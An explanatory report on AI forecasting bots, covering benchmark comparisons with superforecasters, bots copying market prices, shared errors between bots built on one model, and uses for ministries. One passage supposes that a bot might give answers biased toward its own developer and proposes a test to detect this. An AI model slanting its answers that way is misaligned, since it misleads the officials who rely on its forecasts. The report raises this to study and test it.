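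Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the human forecasts in the comparison are out of date. *Not So Fast*, its response, points out that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, though they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare them with the superforecasters. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. That round will provide more recent human forecasts, but Good Judgment's objection about working conditions will still apply if the superforecasters again work alone.

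Early leads on ForecastBench can also disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, but only one still was by April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). One member of the institute's expert panel warned that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

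### Forecasting or copying the market?

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying people. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price it was given. On ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50, that forecaster would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

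Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, including the superforecasters. They had also seen the prices, and their result rests on 57 settled market questions. The institute's own simple models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they would have done better by copying it exactly. Those models lack the research tools of the leading bots, so their results don't show how Cassi's system would do without a price.

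This matters to a ministry because its most useful questions often have no prediction market. If it asks how a draft law would affect the number of AI accidents, a bot has no crowd forecast to use.

Some evidence suggests that the best bots' forecasts contain information that market prices don't. FutureSearch has made 6% since June by betting $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi where its AI's forecasts differed from the price, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. A bot that only copied market prices couldn't have made these profits. But FutureSearch's record covers only three months, and people who lose money this way seldom tell newspapers, so press reports probably overrepresent successes.

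The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market and relied heavily on market data, while the superforecasters beat both. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so this was also a small test.

### Does the skill carry over to AI questions?

None of these results measures how well bots forecast AI. Metaculus included AI among the 17 subjects in its 2026 tournament, but its analysis breaks down the scores by question type, not subject. If the 99 shared questions were spread evenly across subjects, about six would be about AI, far too few to compare forecasters.

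One earlier AI question shows that a single result can prove little. Metaculus asked whether one of its bots would reach the top 100 in its Cup in early 2025. The Pros gave this a 0.7% chance, since the bots were ranked 277th and 299th at the time, while the bots gave it 81%. A bot did reach the top 100, but Metaculus says the bots had failed to find their current rank and were optimistic about AI progress. An answer like that is worth about 475 points, enough to raise the average over 100 questions by almost five points.

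Astral Codex Ten writes that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts think these underestimates reflect one large error repeated across many related questions, and don't expect the pattern to continue. Others think forecasters' usual method, which is to start from past frequencies and adjust slightly, works badly for AI.

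If the second group is right, the standard prompt may make the problem worse. Metaculus's prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for elections and wars, but not for fast-moving AI benchmarks such as FrontierMath. A developer could test this cheaply by running the same bot with and without the reminder on a few hundred AI questions. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't seem to be enough. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

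### Particular problems of asking AI about AI

A language model's training data ends some months before its release, and builders may go on using the model for a year or more. On its leaderboard, Metaculus counts only the forecasts from a model's first year, because accuracy tends to fall as the training data ages. The problem is probably worse for questions about AI than for most others, because year-old information about the best AI models is badly out of date. Searching the news helps, but only if the search finds the latest results and the model gives them more weight than what it learned in training.

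Bots may also share mistakes. In Metaculus's survey of bot builders after the spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents outside its own staff had all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the expected squared error by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 27% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7. That correlation is only illustrative, but Metaculus's results are consistent with shared errors. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, so adding bots beyond the second made little difference. The added bots were also weaker, which could equally explain the result.

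A ministry that buys forecasts from three companies might be getting all three from the same AI model. If all three companies say that a dangerous capability is unlikely within a year, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ministry should ask each supplier which models it uses, and insist that the forecasts come from models made by at least two developers.

The AI companies also make the models behind the forecasts that a ministry would use to judge them. A bot built on an OpenAI model may have to forecast whether OpenAI will report a serious incident. Training a model to discuss its maker carefully could be enough to bias the answer, even if the company didn't intend it. The tournament results can't show whether this happens, but a simple test could. Bots based on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models could answer the same 100 questions about the three companies, and the organisers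 could check whether each bot was too favourable to its own maker. At $3 a forecast, the test would cost $900.

Relying on these companies has other risks too. A company can withdraw a model during a project, which interrupts the model's track record, and questions sent to a company's servers could reveal what an agency is worried about. The agency can avoid both problems by running a model with published weights on its own computers. In 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots used such a model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and scored 7.2. The best of Metaculus's bots scored 11.3, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The agency might lose little accuracy, but it would still have to trust how DeepSeek trained the model.

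### What cheap forecasts would change

Low prices would help most with conditional forecasts. Separating a law's effect from the effects of ten events that might lead to it takes a forecast with and without the law for each of the 1,024 combinations of those events. Nobody would pay people to make all 2,048 forecasts, but a bot could make them for about $6,000 at $3 each. Combining the forecasts would also require the probability of each combination, and averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that the model repeated across all 1,024.

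No one knows whether bots are good enough for this. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions and expected gradual improvement. The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's true effect, which they can't do with a country's history. The game is a good test of whether a bot understands causes, but success wouldn't show that the bot can predict the effects of a parliament's AI law.

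Cheap forecasts would also make early warning more practical, since a bot can update a hundred questions every day. However, frequent updates produce false alarms. If random variation gives each question a 1% chance of crossing its alarm level on a given day, a ministry following 100 questions will get about one false alarm a day. It could require a forecast to stay above the level for several days, or send doubtful alarms to human forecasters. People may still be better than AI at questions that take years to settle. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks so, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

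Someone still has to choose which questions to ask, though Mantic's co-founder says the most advanced models can now write their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A model could suggest a hundred questions about AI accidents, but only the ministry knows which safeguards it can afford and what probability would change its decision. A private office that rejects percentages as too technical would presumably also reject them from a bot. Telling the Future suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones.

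Low prices could even make forecasts easier to misuse. If a forecast costs $10,000, an official will probably ask once and accept the answer, but at $3 the official can try twenty wordings and show the minister whichever result supports the policy they already prefer. A department could prevent this by fixing the wording before anyone sees a forecast and recording every question its staff ask the bot.
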